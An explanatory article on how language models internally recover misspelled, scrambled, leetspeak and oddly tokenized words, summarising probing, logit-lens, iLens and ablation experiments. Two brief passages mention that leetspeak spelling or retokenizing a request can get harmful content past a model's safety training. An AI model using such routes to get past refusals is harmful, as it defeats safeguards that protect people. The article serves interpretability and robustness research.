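# How language models recover the meaning of misspelled, scrambled and leetspeak words

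## What does a language model receive when a word is misspelled?

Word recovery is the process by which a language model's internal states come to represent the intended word when the input is misspelled, scrambled or otherwise altered. A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and the model receives these tokens instead of letters. One wrong letter usually changes the tokens, yet the model often responds to "youneg" as if the user had typed "young". Researchers have looked for the reason inside the models, mostly in open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download and inspect. Word recovery matters for reliability because people often mistype, and for safety because a person can write a harmful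 request in leetspeak (digits or symbols in place of letters, as in "h4cker") and the model may understand it without refusing it.

### Tokens

Most current models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding. As *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes, the procedure starts with a large body of text split into bytes, which for plain English are single characters. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units, joins them into a new unit, adds that unit to the vocabulary, and repeats. To tokenize a new text, the program splits it into bytes and applies the same joins in the same order, so the same word always yields the same tokens. Frequent words end up as single tokens and rare ones as several, as *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) notes.

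A typing error turns a frequent word into a rare string. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "young" is a single token, but "youneg" is split into "you" and "neg". The extra "e" separates "n" from "g", so the tokenizer can't make any join that needs those two letters side by side. The resulting pieces spell other things, such as "you", a very common word unrelated to age.

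Every token has a number, which the model uses to look up a vector, called the token's embedding, in a table learned during training. The lookup doesn't use the token's spelling, so the embedding for "neg" need not resemble the one for "young". When the input is "youneg", the model receives the vectors for "you" and "neg" instead of the vector for "young", so it can recover the meaning "young" only by computing it.

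### Layers and hidden states

Large language models are generally transformers, the standard architecture according to Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025). A transformer passes the embeddings through a stack of layers and keeps one vector for each token position, which each layer updates. The vector after a given layer is the hidden state at that position and layer. For example, the ordinary-sized model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector.

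A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions; it consists of several heads, each with its own pattern of which positions to draw on. The feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the running vector h. Each adds its output to it:

h ← h + attention(h at this position and earlier ones)

h ← h + feed-forward(h)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its starting value comes from the token embedding, according to the review in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). When a middle layer adds something like "young" to the vector at "neg", the original "neg" remains unless some component also adds its opposite. One hidden state can therefore carry both the intended word and traces of the misspelling.

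In decoder models, the kind behind most chatbots, each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions, so the hidden states at "you" form without access to "neg". Earlier text may make "young" likely, but the spelling of the whole word first becomes available at its last token. Kaplan and colleagues find word-level representations at that token. They use the term detokenization for the process that combines several tokens into one representation of a word, mainly in early and middle layers.

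### Kinds of alteration

Experimenters alter words in several ways, and results for one kind do not automatically hold for another.

| Alteration | "young" becomes |
|---|---|
| Insertion of a letter | youneg |
| Deletion of a letter | youg |
| Substitution of a letter | yoing |
| Swap of two neighbours | yuong |
| Scrambled interior, first and last letters in place | ynuog |
| Symbol or digit for a letter (leetspeak) | y0ung |

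The first four are the classic typing errors. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) generate them from real keyboard layouts, so a wrong letter tends to be next to the right one on the keyboard. English readers judged about 10 of 15 such sentences natural, compared with fewer than 5 of 15 when the errors were generated without regard to the keyboard. Models also performed better on the realistic errors, possibly because their training text contains many like them.

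The number of pieces a misspelled word is split into is a poor guide to how much the misspelling harms accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B a hundred school mathematics word problems from the GSM8K dataset and altered about a tenth of the words. Swapping letters cut accuracy from 0.95 to 0.79. Character errors typical of scanning software split the text into more pieces than the swaps did, but accuracy fell only to 0.91. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the harm depends on whether the pieces follow patterns familiar from training.

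They also tried to separate the effect of fragmentation from that of length, since breaking a word into more tokens makes the prompt longer. Fillers such as "um" lengthen a prompt without breaking any words, and they barely lowered scores. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.845 on clean GSM8K problems and 0.840 with fillers, but 0.706 with mistyped keys and 0.569 with swaps. A direct comparison at equal length was less clear. When prompts averaged 62 tokens in every condition, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.662 with harmless padding, slightly lower with mistyped keys (0.642) and slightly higher with swaps (0.682). Stronger evidence comes from a regression over 4,160 cases that models had answered correctly from clean text. Fragmentation was the best single predictor of a switch to a wrong answer, and the odds of a switch nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in fragmentation.

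Retokenization belongs in a different category, because it changes the tokens and leaves every character alone. The usual token sequence for a text is its canonical tokenization, but the vocabulary nearly always permits others. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, write the full set for a string x as

T(x) = { t : decode(t) = x },

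that is, all token sequences that spell out exactly x. The word "young" has four gaps between its letters, and each gap may or may not hold a cut, which gives at most 2⁴ = 16 sequences. "y" followed by "oung" is one of them. A user who types normally never produces it, but an experimenter can feed it to the model directly.

Models tolerate unusual tokenization surprisingly well. Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its performance, averaged over 20 benchmarks, under random retokenization and 90.8% with one token per character. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 73.1% and 62.0%. Larger models tolerate it better. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) found that using one token per character lowered GSM8K scores from 95.6% to 93.0% for Qwen3-32B and from 58.9% to 24.0% for Qwen3-0.6B. Losses also vary by language.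 Across 27 languages, Ghosh and Jyothi measured an average relative loss of about 24% for Llama-3.1-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B, with larger losses in languages that the tokenizer already splits into small pieces.

So splitting a word into unfamiliar tokens hurts a model's performance somewhat even when all the letters are right, and a comparison of "youneg" with "young" mixes two effects, the wrong spelling and the unusual tokens. To separate them, Tsuji and colleagues compare "a / you / neg / swan" with a control, "a / y / oung / swan", which has the same number of tokens but no misspelling. The number of tokens therefore can't explain any difference between the two runs.

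### The puzzle

In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) took sentences from recent news, which the models of the day were unlikely to have memorized, and scrambled the letters of each word in three ways: all letters, all but the first, or all but the first and last. People can read some text of the last kind, though University of Colorado Boulder's *Sramcbled wrods* (2026) cautions that the popular account of this ability is incomplete. Scrambling all the letters is much harsher. It turned "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters" into "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs", and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, restored the original sentence.

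Cao and colleagues scored restoration by edit distance, the number of single-character changes that separate two strings. Their recovery rate is the share of the edit distance between the scrambled sentence and the original that the model removes. GPT-4 recovered about 95% even when every letter was shuffled. GPT-3.5-turbo recovered 73% on fully scrambled text and 90% when the first and last letters stayed in place. Without worked examples in the prompt, no open model scored above zero on fully scrambled text, meaning their outputs were no closer to the original than the scrambled text was.

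In a second test the models answered questions about a scrambled passage. Here a model can guess, or rely on what it already knows, so Cao and colleagues also measured accuracy on passages with random letters in place of the words. They then computed

(accuracy on scrambled text − accuracy on random letters) / (accuracy on clean text − accuracy on random letters).

GPT-4 scored 87.8% on this scale when every word was fully scrambled. Exposure to errors in training may partly explain this result. After further training on partly scrambled Wikipedia text, Llama-2-13B restored fully scrambled sentences better than Falcon-180B, a model about fourteen times its size.

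Altered spelling still lowers the accuracy of later models. Zhu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on four benchmarks with one character changed in a tenth of the words. Average accuracy fell from 0.908 to 0.815 with mistyped keys and to 0.858 with swapped letters. With extended reasoning switched on, it fell further, from 0.905 to 0.758 and 0.818 respectively. Each benchmark contributed only a hundred questions, so small differences mean little, but a nine-point drop over four hundred questions is unlikely to be chance. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller loss from typos alone, roughly 2% for Claude Opus 4.5 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. These tests require the model to work out an answer as well as restore a sentence, and they do not contradict the 2023 result.

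### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Saying that a model "understands" a misspelled word may mean that the model answers correctly, that an observer can decode the intended word from its hidden states, that those states resemble the ones the correctly spelled word produces, or that the model uses the recovered word in later computation. Evidence for one of these is not by itself evidence for the others.

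A correct answer shows only the model's output. The model may have worked out the answer from the rest of the sentence without using the altered word, and Cao and colleagues' random-letter comparison guards against this possibility. *Word Form Matters* (2025) objects that their study compared inputs with outputs and did not examine the internal processing. This objection is fair for GPT-4, since outsiders cannot inspect its hidden states.

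To test whether a word is decodable, researchers often train a probe, which *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) defines as a simple classifier that predicts some labelled feature of the input from the model's internal activations. If the probe predicts the intended word on examples it has not seen, the hidden states contain information about that word. A known problem, mentioned in *Undercurrent* (2026), is that the probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the result from the representation. The logit lens, which compares a hidden state with the model's own vocabulary vectors, needs no such training. In an appendix, Cao and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2 models and found that accuracy on moderately scrambled dialogues rose with depth and model size. However, those probes predicted the answer to a question about the dialogue, so the results don't show whether any single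 scrambled word could be decoded.

Resemblance is a matter of geometry. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Zhuo and colleagues inserted an invisible character after every visible one and found similarities above 0.6 between clean and altered inputs in most layers. These similarities need a baseline, because two unrelated words in the same sentence may also score high. A probe can also identify the intended word when the vectors are not very similar, because the word may occupy a small part of a vector while the rest reflects the odd spelling.

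Whether the model uses the recovered word is a causal question, so experimenters have to interfere with the computation to answer it. In ablation, they switch off a component or remove part of a hidden state and observe what the model can no longer do. Tsuji and colleagues, for example, set the outputs of selected neurons in feed-forward layers to zero. They did the same to randomly chosen neurons for comparison, because almost any damage lowers performance a little.

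Activation patching restores information to a model's computation instead of removing it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it as three runs. For a misspelled word, the experimenter first runs the model on the correctly spelled text and stores its internal values. The experimenter then runs it on the misspelled text and records the worse result. The third run repeats the second with one stored value swapped in. If the right answer returns, the value at that position and layer carried information that the misspelled run lacked and that the rest of the model could use. Because this information came from the clean run, a successful patch shows where it was missing, but not that the model can recover it from the misspelling unaided.

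## Can the intended word be read from the model's hidden states?

Researchers can test whether a model recovers a misspelled word unaided by looking for the intended word in its hidden states without altering its computation. Kaplan and colleagues did this mainly with Llama2-7B, an open-weight model with 32 layers. Before examining which word the hidden states encode, they addressed the easier question of whether the states differ at all between real words and meaningless strings.

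### Words and nonwords

Kaplan and colleagues took 10,000 English words from Project Gutenberg books. The Llama2 tokenizer splits each of these words into two, three or four tokens. To make nonwords, they shuffled the tokens among the words but kept each token in a position where it normally occurs. For example, the "ing" from the end of "directing" could only end a nonword. The words and nonwords therefore contained the same kinds of tokens and differed only in how the tokens were combined.

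The probe was a nearest-neighbour classifier. It found the four labelled examples whose hidden states were closest to that of a new string and classified the string by their labels. Kaplan and colleagues used 80% of the strings as labelled examples and tested the probe on the other 20%. They repeated this for every layer, always using the hidden state at the string's last token. In the first few layers, accuracy was little better than the 50% expected from guessing. It rose sharply between layers 2 and 6, reached 89% at layer 13 and fell slightly after layer 20.

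To test whether the probe was only detecting tokens that often occur together, they took words of three or more tokens and read the hidden state at the second-to-last one. The tokens up to that point also tend to occur together, but the word is still incomplete. Accuracy there reached only 61%. The comparison is not quite even, because the hidden state at the last token reflects one more piece of the word, but the size of the gap suggests that most of the signal depends on a complete word.

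When the probe made mistakes, it tended to reject rare and complex words, such as "Unitarianism", and to accept nonwords that look like real ones, such as "nonwith" and "quadruropic". These mistakes would be expected if the model stores frequent words but lacks some of the less frequent ones. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B showed the same rise and fall across layers.

A hidden state could mark a string as a word without identifying which word it is, however, and this test contained no misspellings.

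### Reading a word with the logit lens

To identify particular words, Kaplan and colleagues adapted the logit lens, a method the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. At its last layer, a language model scores each token in its vocabulary as the possible next token by comparing the hidden state with that token's output vector. The logit lens applies this step to a hidden state from an earlier layer.

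In this form the lens shows what the model is about to predict, which is the wrong question here. After "the cats", a good prediction might be "were", and a hidden state that pointed to "were" would reveal little about whether the model had identified "cats". Kaplan and colleagues therefore replaced the output vectors with the input embeddings. They split "cats" into "ca" and "ts", took the hidden state h at "ts", and looked for the vocabulary item v whose input embedding e matched it best:

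best match = the v for which e(v) · h is largest.

If the best match is "cats", the model has turned the two fragments into a vector close to the one it would have received if the word had not been split. The retrieval rate is the share of words for which this happens at a given layer. Ranking the vocabulary by cosine similarity instead gave almost the same curve.

In their first test, Kaplan and colleagues took words from Wikipedia that are normally single tokens and split each at random into two to five pieces without changing the spelling. They gave the model these pieces after the 100 tokens that preceded the word in the original text. Retrieval was high from layer 8 onwards, peaked above 80% around layer 15, and then declined, possibly because the hidden state begins to represent the next token instead of the current word. The lens retrieved 93.2% of the words in at least one layer.

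The second test used words with typos, made by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter or inserting one. For instance, "development" became "develpoment", which the tokenizer splits into "de", "vel", "p" and "oment". The curve had the same shape but was lower. It also peaked around layer 15, where the hidden state at the last token matched the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time. For 66% of the misspelled words, the correct word could be retrieved from at least one layer.

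The 40% is the success rate at the best single depth. The 66% includes every word that ranks first at any depth, which is a more generous measure but allows for words that emerge earlier or later than most. Both rates are far above chance, because the lens picks one item from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B did better than Llama2-7B on typos.

The drop from above 80% to about 40% is a rough measure of how much harm the wrong letters do beyond the harm from splitting the word. It is rough because the correctly spelled words were split at random, while the tokenizer split the misspelled ones.

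Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiments without the 100 preceding tokens of context and found similar trends with slightly lower rates, so most of the information must come from the fragments themselves. In Llama2-7B, retrieval began to climb only after the fourth layer. If the lens worked just because the last fragment resembles the intended word, as "oment" resembles the end of "development", it should have succeeded in the first layers.

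### Words that have no token of their own

The logit lens can only return tokens in the model's vocabulary. The tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", so the whole word has no embedding of its own to match. For such words, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024), a technique in which the model itself puts a hidden state into words.

The test runs the model twice. In the first run, the model reads ordinary text that ends with "unhappiness", and the experimenter saves the hidden state at the last token from one layer. In the second, the model reads the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", with the saved vector in place of the embedding for X. The test succeeds only if the model's continuation contains every token of the original word in order. Since the second prompt doesn't contain "unhappiness", the model can only get the word from the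 saved vector.

Llama2-7B repeated the word 64% of the time when given vectors from layers 5 to 7, even though it had never received such vectors as input during training. Across all layers, it repeated 77.4% of the words at least once.

Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the missing words may not be in the model's internal vocabulary. That is plausible but hard to establish from a failure to read them out. A hidden state might hold a word in a form that the first layer can't use, for example because the state also carries a lot of information about the surrounding sentence. A successful reading doesn't prove that the word was complete when the experimenter saved the vector, because the second run sends that vector through the whole model again and may complete the word then.

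Further evidence that these vectors stand for whole words comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who used them to give multi-token words new single entries in Llama2-7B's vocabulary. They converted each saved vector to the format of the model's input and output tables and trained two small correction matrices, but left the model's own weights unchanged. On Wikipedia text, the expanded model predicted the next token correctly 51.9% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the original. Accuracy was 47.3% when they instead started from the average of each word's token embeddings. The difference was much larger on Arabic Wikipedia, where accuracy was 53.2% with the saved vectors and 21.1% with the averages.

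The same work shows that the share of words with a whole-word representation varies between text sources. Patchscopes could extract a usable vector for 72.9% of the multi-token words tested from English Wikipedia, 58.3% of those from biomedical abstracts and only 16.0% of those from Arabic Wikipedia. A model is presumably less likely to recover a misspelled word if it has no whole-word representation of the correct spelling.

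The Patchscopes test included no misspelled words, and the typo test included only words that are single tokens when spelled correctly, which means they were common. Neither test covered misspelled rare words, such as drug names or surnames, which matter in practice.

### How the pieces become a word

Kaplan and colleagues call the model's internal stock of words an inner lexicon, by analogy with the mental lexicon that psychologists attribute to people. The inner lexicon is larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary because it includes words that the tokenizer splits, like "unhappiness". They describe it as "soft" because several vectors may combine to form a word and more than one layer may store it. They propose that the model first uses attention to gather the pieces of a word at its last token, then uses its feed-forward layers to look up the whole word.

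For the first step, they measured how strongly the second token attends to the first in 5,571 two-token words from Wikipedia. For comparison, they measured how strongly single-token words attend to the preceding token, which belongs to a different word. In layers 1 and 2, attention within the split words was clearly higher than in the comparison. It then fell by up to 90%, and from layer 3 to layer 17 it was lower than in the comparison. Words of three and four tokens showed a similar pattern. The last token seems to receive the necessary information from the earlier tokens almost immediately and to attend to them little afterwards.

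Feucht and colleagues reported a related finding in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024). The model's representations at the last token of a multi-token word or multi-word name lose information about the preceding tokens, while those at a single-token word keep it. Both teams' results would make sense if the model no longer needs the separate tokens once it has combined them into a word or name. Both teams concluded that models have an implicit vocabulary beyond the tokenizer's.

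The second step rests on a 2021 proposal by Geva and colleagues that feed-forward layers work like a memory of keys and values, in which a pattern in the incoming vector acts as the key and the layer adds the stored vector that goes with it. On this account, the combined traces of "un", "h" and "appiness" would act as the key to a vector for "unhappiness". If the match need only be approximate, the fragments of "develpoment" could also trigger the vector for "development". That would explain how a lexicon of correct spellings can help with incorrect ones, although no experiment here tests the approximate match directly.

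Kaplan and colleagues searched for the lookup by applying the logit lens to the output of each feed-forward layer, instead of to the hidden state, for the words with typos. The intended word appeared in these outputs a few layers before it appeared in the hidden state. In the introduction, they report that this happened for 85% of the words, but in their account of the experiment they give 70%, which is the safer figure to use.

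They also tested whether the feed-forward outputs produce the word, since timing alone does not prove it. This time they used correctly spelled words ending in "ing", "ion" or "est" and split each before its ending, as in "eat" and "ing". For each word, they set to zero the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word. These came from one or two layers, about 5% of the total. Retrieval of the whole word fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of outputs at random had little or no effect.

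They then tested whether the loss affects the model's answers. Llama2-7B completed "The capital of [country] is" correctly 95% of the time when the country's name was a single token and 88% of the time when they split the name in two. Accuracy on the split names fell to 74% when they removed random feed-forward outputs and to 41% when they removed the outputs that matched the country's name. The fair comparison is between 74% and 41%, because even random removals lowered accuracy, probably because feed-forward layers also help the model recall facts. The model still appears to rely on the assembled name to answer the question.

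It would be easy to read this sequence of experiments as a complete account of how models handle typos. Only part of it used misspelled words:

| Claim | Test | Words in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Attention gathers the pieces in layers 1 and 2 | Attention weights | Correctly spelled |
| Feed-forward layers write the whole word | Logit lens on feed-forward outputs | With typos |
| The last token's hidden state matches the whole word | Logit lens on hidden states | Correctly spelled; with typos |
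| The match depends on those feed-forward outputs | Ablation | Correctly spelled |
| The model can repeat the word from one vector | Patchscopes | Correctly spelled |

For misspelled words, there is direct evidence that the intended word appears in the model's hidden states and that feed-forward outputs contain it first. It is an extrapolation to say that attention gathers the fragments of a misspelling in the same two layers, or that recovery fails without the feed-forward outputs. Typos could well need something extra, because a fragment like the stray "p" in "develpoment" is misleading, unlike the pieces of "unhappiness".

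### A newer readout and more models

Llama2-7B dates from 2023, but *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence. It tested 18 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on five tasks, one of which uses misspellings. The logit lens assumes that a hidden state in an early layer uses the same format as the vectors in the model's tables, but often it does not. The paper's method addresses this weakness.

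iLens lets the model do the conversion. It takes the hidden state at one position and layer and passes it through all the remaining layers, but allows it to attend only to itself. With v as the selected hidden state, each remaining layer computes

v ← v + w × attention(v alone)

v ← v + w × feed-forward(v)

and the model's usual output step then turns the result into a probability for every vocabulary item. Because no other position can contribute after the chosen layer, anything that comes out must have been in the selected hidden state or in the model's weights.

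The factor w is 1 for the first 80% of the model's depth, then shrinks steadily to 0.01 at the last layer. This weakens the late layers, which tend to convert the current word into a prediction of the next one. On average across the 18 models, weakening these layers made the intended word easier to recover on the typo task but made next-token predictions worse. This supports Kaplan and colleagues' explanation of why retrieval declines after the middle layers.

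In the typo task the model reads a sentence that ends in a common misspelling, and the experimenter applies the readout at the last fragment. There are 50 such sentences. The readout succeeds at a layer if the intended word is among its ten most probable items, in any of six forms that differ in capitals and in whether a space comes first. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also record the depth at which this first happens, as a percentage of the model's layers. A word that never appears counts as 100%. The averages for five of the models are as follows, with lower numbers meaning earlier recovery:

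| Model | iLens | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | Similarity to input embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.9% | 45.8% | 86.7% | 51.2% |
| OLMo3-7B | 29.6% | 71.8% | 69.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.5% | 44.4% | 64.2% | 9.6% |
| Gemma3-12B | 20.8% | 70.1% | 78.2% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.9% | 43.0% | 72.5% | 19.5% |

With iLens, the intended word first appears, on average, between a fifth and a third of the way through each model. In Qwen3.5-9B, which has 32 layers, that is around layer 7. Model size makes no obvious difference, since the word appears slightly later in the 27-billion-parameter model than in the ones with 4, 9 and 12 billion.

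These averages also limit how many words iLens can have missed. If a fifth of the words had never appeared, they alone would have added 20 points to the average. Gemma3-12B's average of 20.8% therefore means that iLens found at least 79% of the words in some layer of that model. By the same reasoning, it found at least 70% in OLMo3-7B, the lowest figure among the five models. These results are broadly in line with the 66% for Llama2-7B, but the newer test is easier in some ways because it accepts the top ten items instead of only the first and uses common misspellings, which probably appeared in the models' training data. Earlier words in the sentence may also help. Replacing the misspelling with an unrelated string would show how many words the models can guess from context alone.

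Averaged over words, the intended word was among the top ten in only 16% of Qwen3.5-9B's layers and 35% of OLMo3-7B's, with the other three models in between. A readout at one arbitrary layer could therefore easily miss a word that the model had recovered. A later section discusses why estimates of the depth differ so much between studies.

The method in the last column of the table ranks the vocabulary by cosine similarity to the input embeddings, which is nearly the same as Kaplan and colleagues' version of the logit lens. It beats every other method on OLMo3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B but finds almost nothing on Gemma3-12B, even though iLens recovers most of the words from that model. A researcher who had used only input embeddings would have wrongly concluded that Gemma3-12B does not recover misspelled words. The method fails there because it does not match the model's format, so a negative result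 from one readout is weak evidence that the information is missing.

The very early successes in that column also call for some caution, because a model has computed little by 10% of its depth. The embedding of the last fragment may already be close to that of the intended word. If so, the readout would find the word before the model had recovered it. This is unlikely for Llama2-7B, which had low retrieval in its first layers. Banayeeanzade and colleagues measure from the first layer onwards and leave out the raw embedding, so their scores cannot rule it out for OLMo3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B.

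Patchscopes did worst on the typo task, with an average depth above 92% for all five models. This is compatible with its 64% success on correctly spelled words because the two tests were set up differently. Kaplan and colleagues asked the model to repeat a word and let it write out all the tokens, whereas Banayeeanzade and colleagues used the technique's default prompt and scored only the next token.

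Unlike a simple comparison with embeddings, iLens runs the remaining layers, so some of the recovery may take place during the readout. When it finds "development" from layer 7, the hidden state at that layer may contain the finished word, or it may contain the information later layers use to finish it. In either case, the result shows that by layer 7 the word can be recovered from the last token without further input from the rest of the text. This agrees well with the early burst of attention in Llama2-7B.

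### Readable information and the model's use of it

The Jacobian lens in the table comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which is also the source of the typo task. It looks for words that the model is disposed to say. For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change in a hidden state would change the model's final hidden states at that position and all later ones, and average this over a thousand passages of text. The result is a matrix J that translates hidden states of that layer into the format of the last one:

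readout = softmax(W × norm(J × h)),

where W is the model's table of output vectors, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In roughly the first third of the layers the readouts are mostly noise, which helps to explain why this lens finds misspelled words so late.

Like the logit lens, it can return only single tokens. It gives the fragments "black" and "ext" on a passage about blackmail, and "phot" when the underlying idea is photosynthesis. To get around this, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each of about 12,700 common words by averaging the model's hidden states at the ends of passages that lead up to that word. These vectors let them read "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. Such a method could in principle cover the misspelled rare words that the other tests leave out.

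Their experiments, mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, show two ways a readout can differ from the model's computation. First, the model may use information that the readout does not show. In one test, the model read a passage in British spelling and had to predict the next word. It continued with "colour", so it was using the dialect, but the dialect's name rarely or never appeared in the readout. When the question asked for the dialect instead, the name appeared at several positions in the same passage. In another test, a past-tense sentence shifted a probe for tense by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. A model might likewise use a misspelled word's meaning without holding a vector that resembles the intended word.

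Second, a model may not need the information a readout shows, or may need it only for some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that imply something without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country or a country that the sentence does not describe. Then they removed the component for "France" from the hidden states in a band of fairly early layers and compared the answers over 63 items. The model could still name the implied country almost as well as before, but it failed about five times as often when it had to avoid that country. Removing the component for a different country had a much smaller effect.

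A decoder would have found "France" in those layers whichever question came next, but only one of the two answers depended on it. Similarly, a decoder may find "development" in the hidden states that follow "develpoment" even when the model's output doesn't depend on it.

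## Does the model use the recovered word?

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on a recovered word by interfering with the recovery and seeing whether the answer gets worse. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Zhipeng Yang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on the chat versions of three open-weight models: Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their input was correctly spelled text split into one token per letter, so "cat" reached the model as "c", "a" and "t". The model only had to work out which word the letters spelled.

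### How well models cope with single letters

Yang and colleagues set out to explain Zheng and colleagues' finding that chat models keep most of their performance on such input. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 79.4%, which is between the figures for the Qwen and OLMo models described earlier. All three models kept more when they could answer freely than when they had to pick an option immediately, perhaps because a longer answer gives the model its own normally tokenized words to build on.

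Giving the model one token per letter improves its accuracy on a few tasks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct counted the letters in a string correctly 73.5% of the time with one token per letter, compared with 66.5% with normal tokens. It chose the right description of a piece of code 82.9% of the time with one token per letter, compared with 68.6% with normal tokens.

Base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, do far worse. One began its reply to a recipe request with "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues suspected that base models identify the words, take them to be misspelled, and continue in the same style. They gave the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B single words cut into letters and asked for each word back. The base model got 90.8% right and the chat model 92.0%, so a model can identify most words and still fail to write a sensible reply.

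The base models seem to lack a clear boundary between the request and the reply. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B to follow instructions, 79% of the words in its replies to letter-by-letter requests were common English words. The figure fell to 7% when they left out the markers that separate the two turns.

### The word recovery score

Yang and colleagues looked for the intended words in the hidden states at the letters, using a readout of the logit lens type. At each letter position j and layer ℓ, the readout gives a probability for every item in the vocabulary. They keep the K most probable items, with K = 5 in the main experiments, and pool them over the whole text:

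P(ℓ) = all items in the top K at any position j

R(ℓ) = (number of items of T that are in P(ℓ)) / (number of items in T),

where T is the set of tokens that the tokenizer would normally have produced.

For example, the invented text "the cat sat" normally has three tokens. Split into letters, it has nine positions, not counting spaces, so the pool at one layer holds up to 45 candidates. If "the" is a candidate at its final "e" and "cat" at its final "t", but "sat" appears nowhere in the pool, the score is 2/3, or 67%.

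The pooling can inflate the score. Hidden states also carry predictions of the next word, so "sat" might already be a candidate at the end of "cat". The score would then be 100% before the model had read any of the letters in "sat". In longer texts, words can also match by chance. A question with 130 letters has up to 650 candidates per layer, which could easily include words like "the".

Yang and colleagues checked for this by counting a word only if it appears at one of its own letters. The scores fell slightly, but the ranking of models and datasets and the way the score changes from layer to layer stayed the same. Varying K from 1 to 20 raised or lowered the whole curve without changing its shape. The stricter count excludes the case where "sat" appears too early. It still accepts a lucky guess at the first letter, since "sat" is a likely continuation of "the cat s".

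They compared the score with the accuracy each model loses when its input arrives as letters. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science exams, the results were:

| Model | Recovery score | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 3.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.9% | 35.8 points |

The recovery score does not predict robustness across model families. Qwen2.5-7B recovered the fewest words but lost the least accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered more words and lost about fifteen times as much accuracy.

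One likely reason is that the readout suits some models better than others, as did the comparison to input embeddings, which found almost nothing in Gemma3-12B. Qwen2.5-7B may hold many more words than the 53.8% suggests, in a form the readout misses. Llama-3.2-3B is also the smallest of the three, and small models tend to lose more from unusual tokens. A model may also recover a word without responding to the text as it normally would, like the base models that could repeat words but not answer. In another example, *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) notes that retokenizing a request can get it past a model's safety training without changing a character.

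The score is more useful for comparisons within one model, for instance between layers or before and after an intervention.

### Removing the word from the hidden states

In their first intervention, Yang and colleagues removed the recovered words from the hidden states and let the model carry on. For a single word with vector w, the operation on a hidden state h is

h ← h − (h · w) w.

h · w measures how far h extends in the direction of w, and the subtraction removes that part. The rest of the hidden state, including any information about spelling, position and context, should stay the same. Performance fell consistently, as expected if later layers use the recovered word.

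As printed, the formula is correct only if w has length 1. If its length is c, the subtraction leaves 1 − c² times the original component. At c = 0.5, three quarters of the component would remain. At c = 2, it would be three times as large and point the opposite way, and the damage might then come from what the experimenters had added. The vectors in a model's vocabulary table do not all have length 1. Rescaling them to length 1 first solves the problem. A paper can easily leave that step out of its notation, so anyone who repeats the experiment should check whether it was done.

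Even a perfect removal of "France" also weakens "French" and probably "Paris", because related words have vectors that point in similar directions. A drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret without comparing it to the drop from random removals, which also lowered accuracy in Kaplan and colleagues' test with capital cities.

### Blocking attention between the letters of a word

The second intervention acts earlier, on the process that assembles the word. The "t" in "cat" can be combined with the "c" and the "a" only if some attention head brings them in. Yang and colleagues call attention between letters of the same word in-group attention. To block it, they change the attention scores before the model turns them into weights:

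A(j, k) ← −∞ for all positions j and k in the same word.

A score of −∞ becomes a weight of zero. Attention between different words stays intact. (Read literally, the rule includes j = k, so a letter can't attend to itself either, which goes slightly beyond the stated purpose.)

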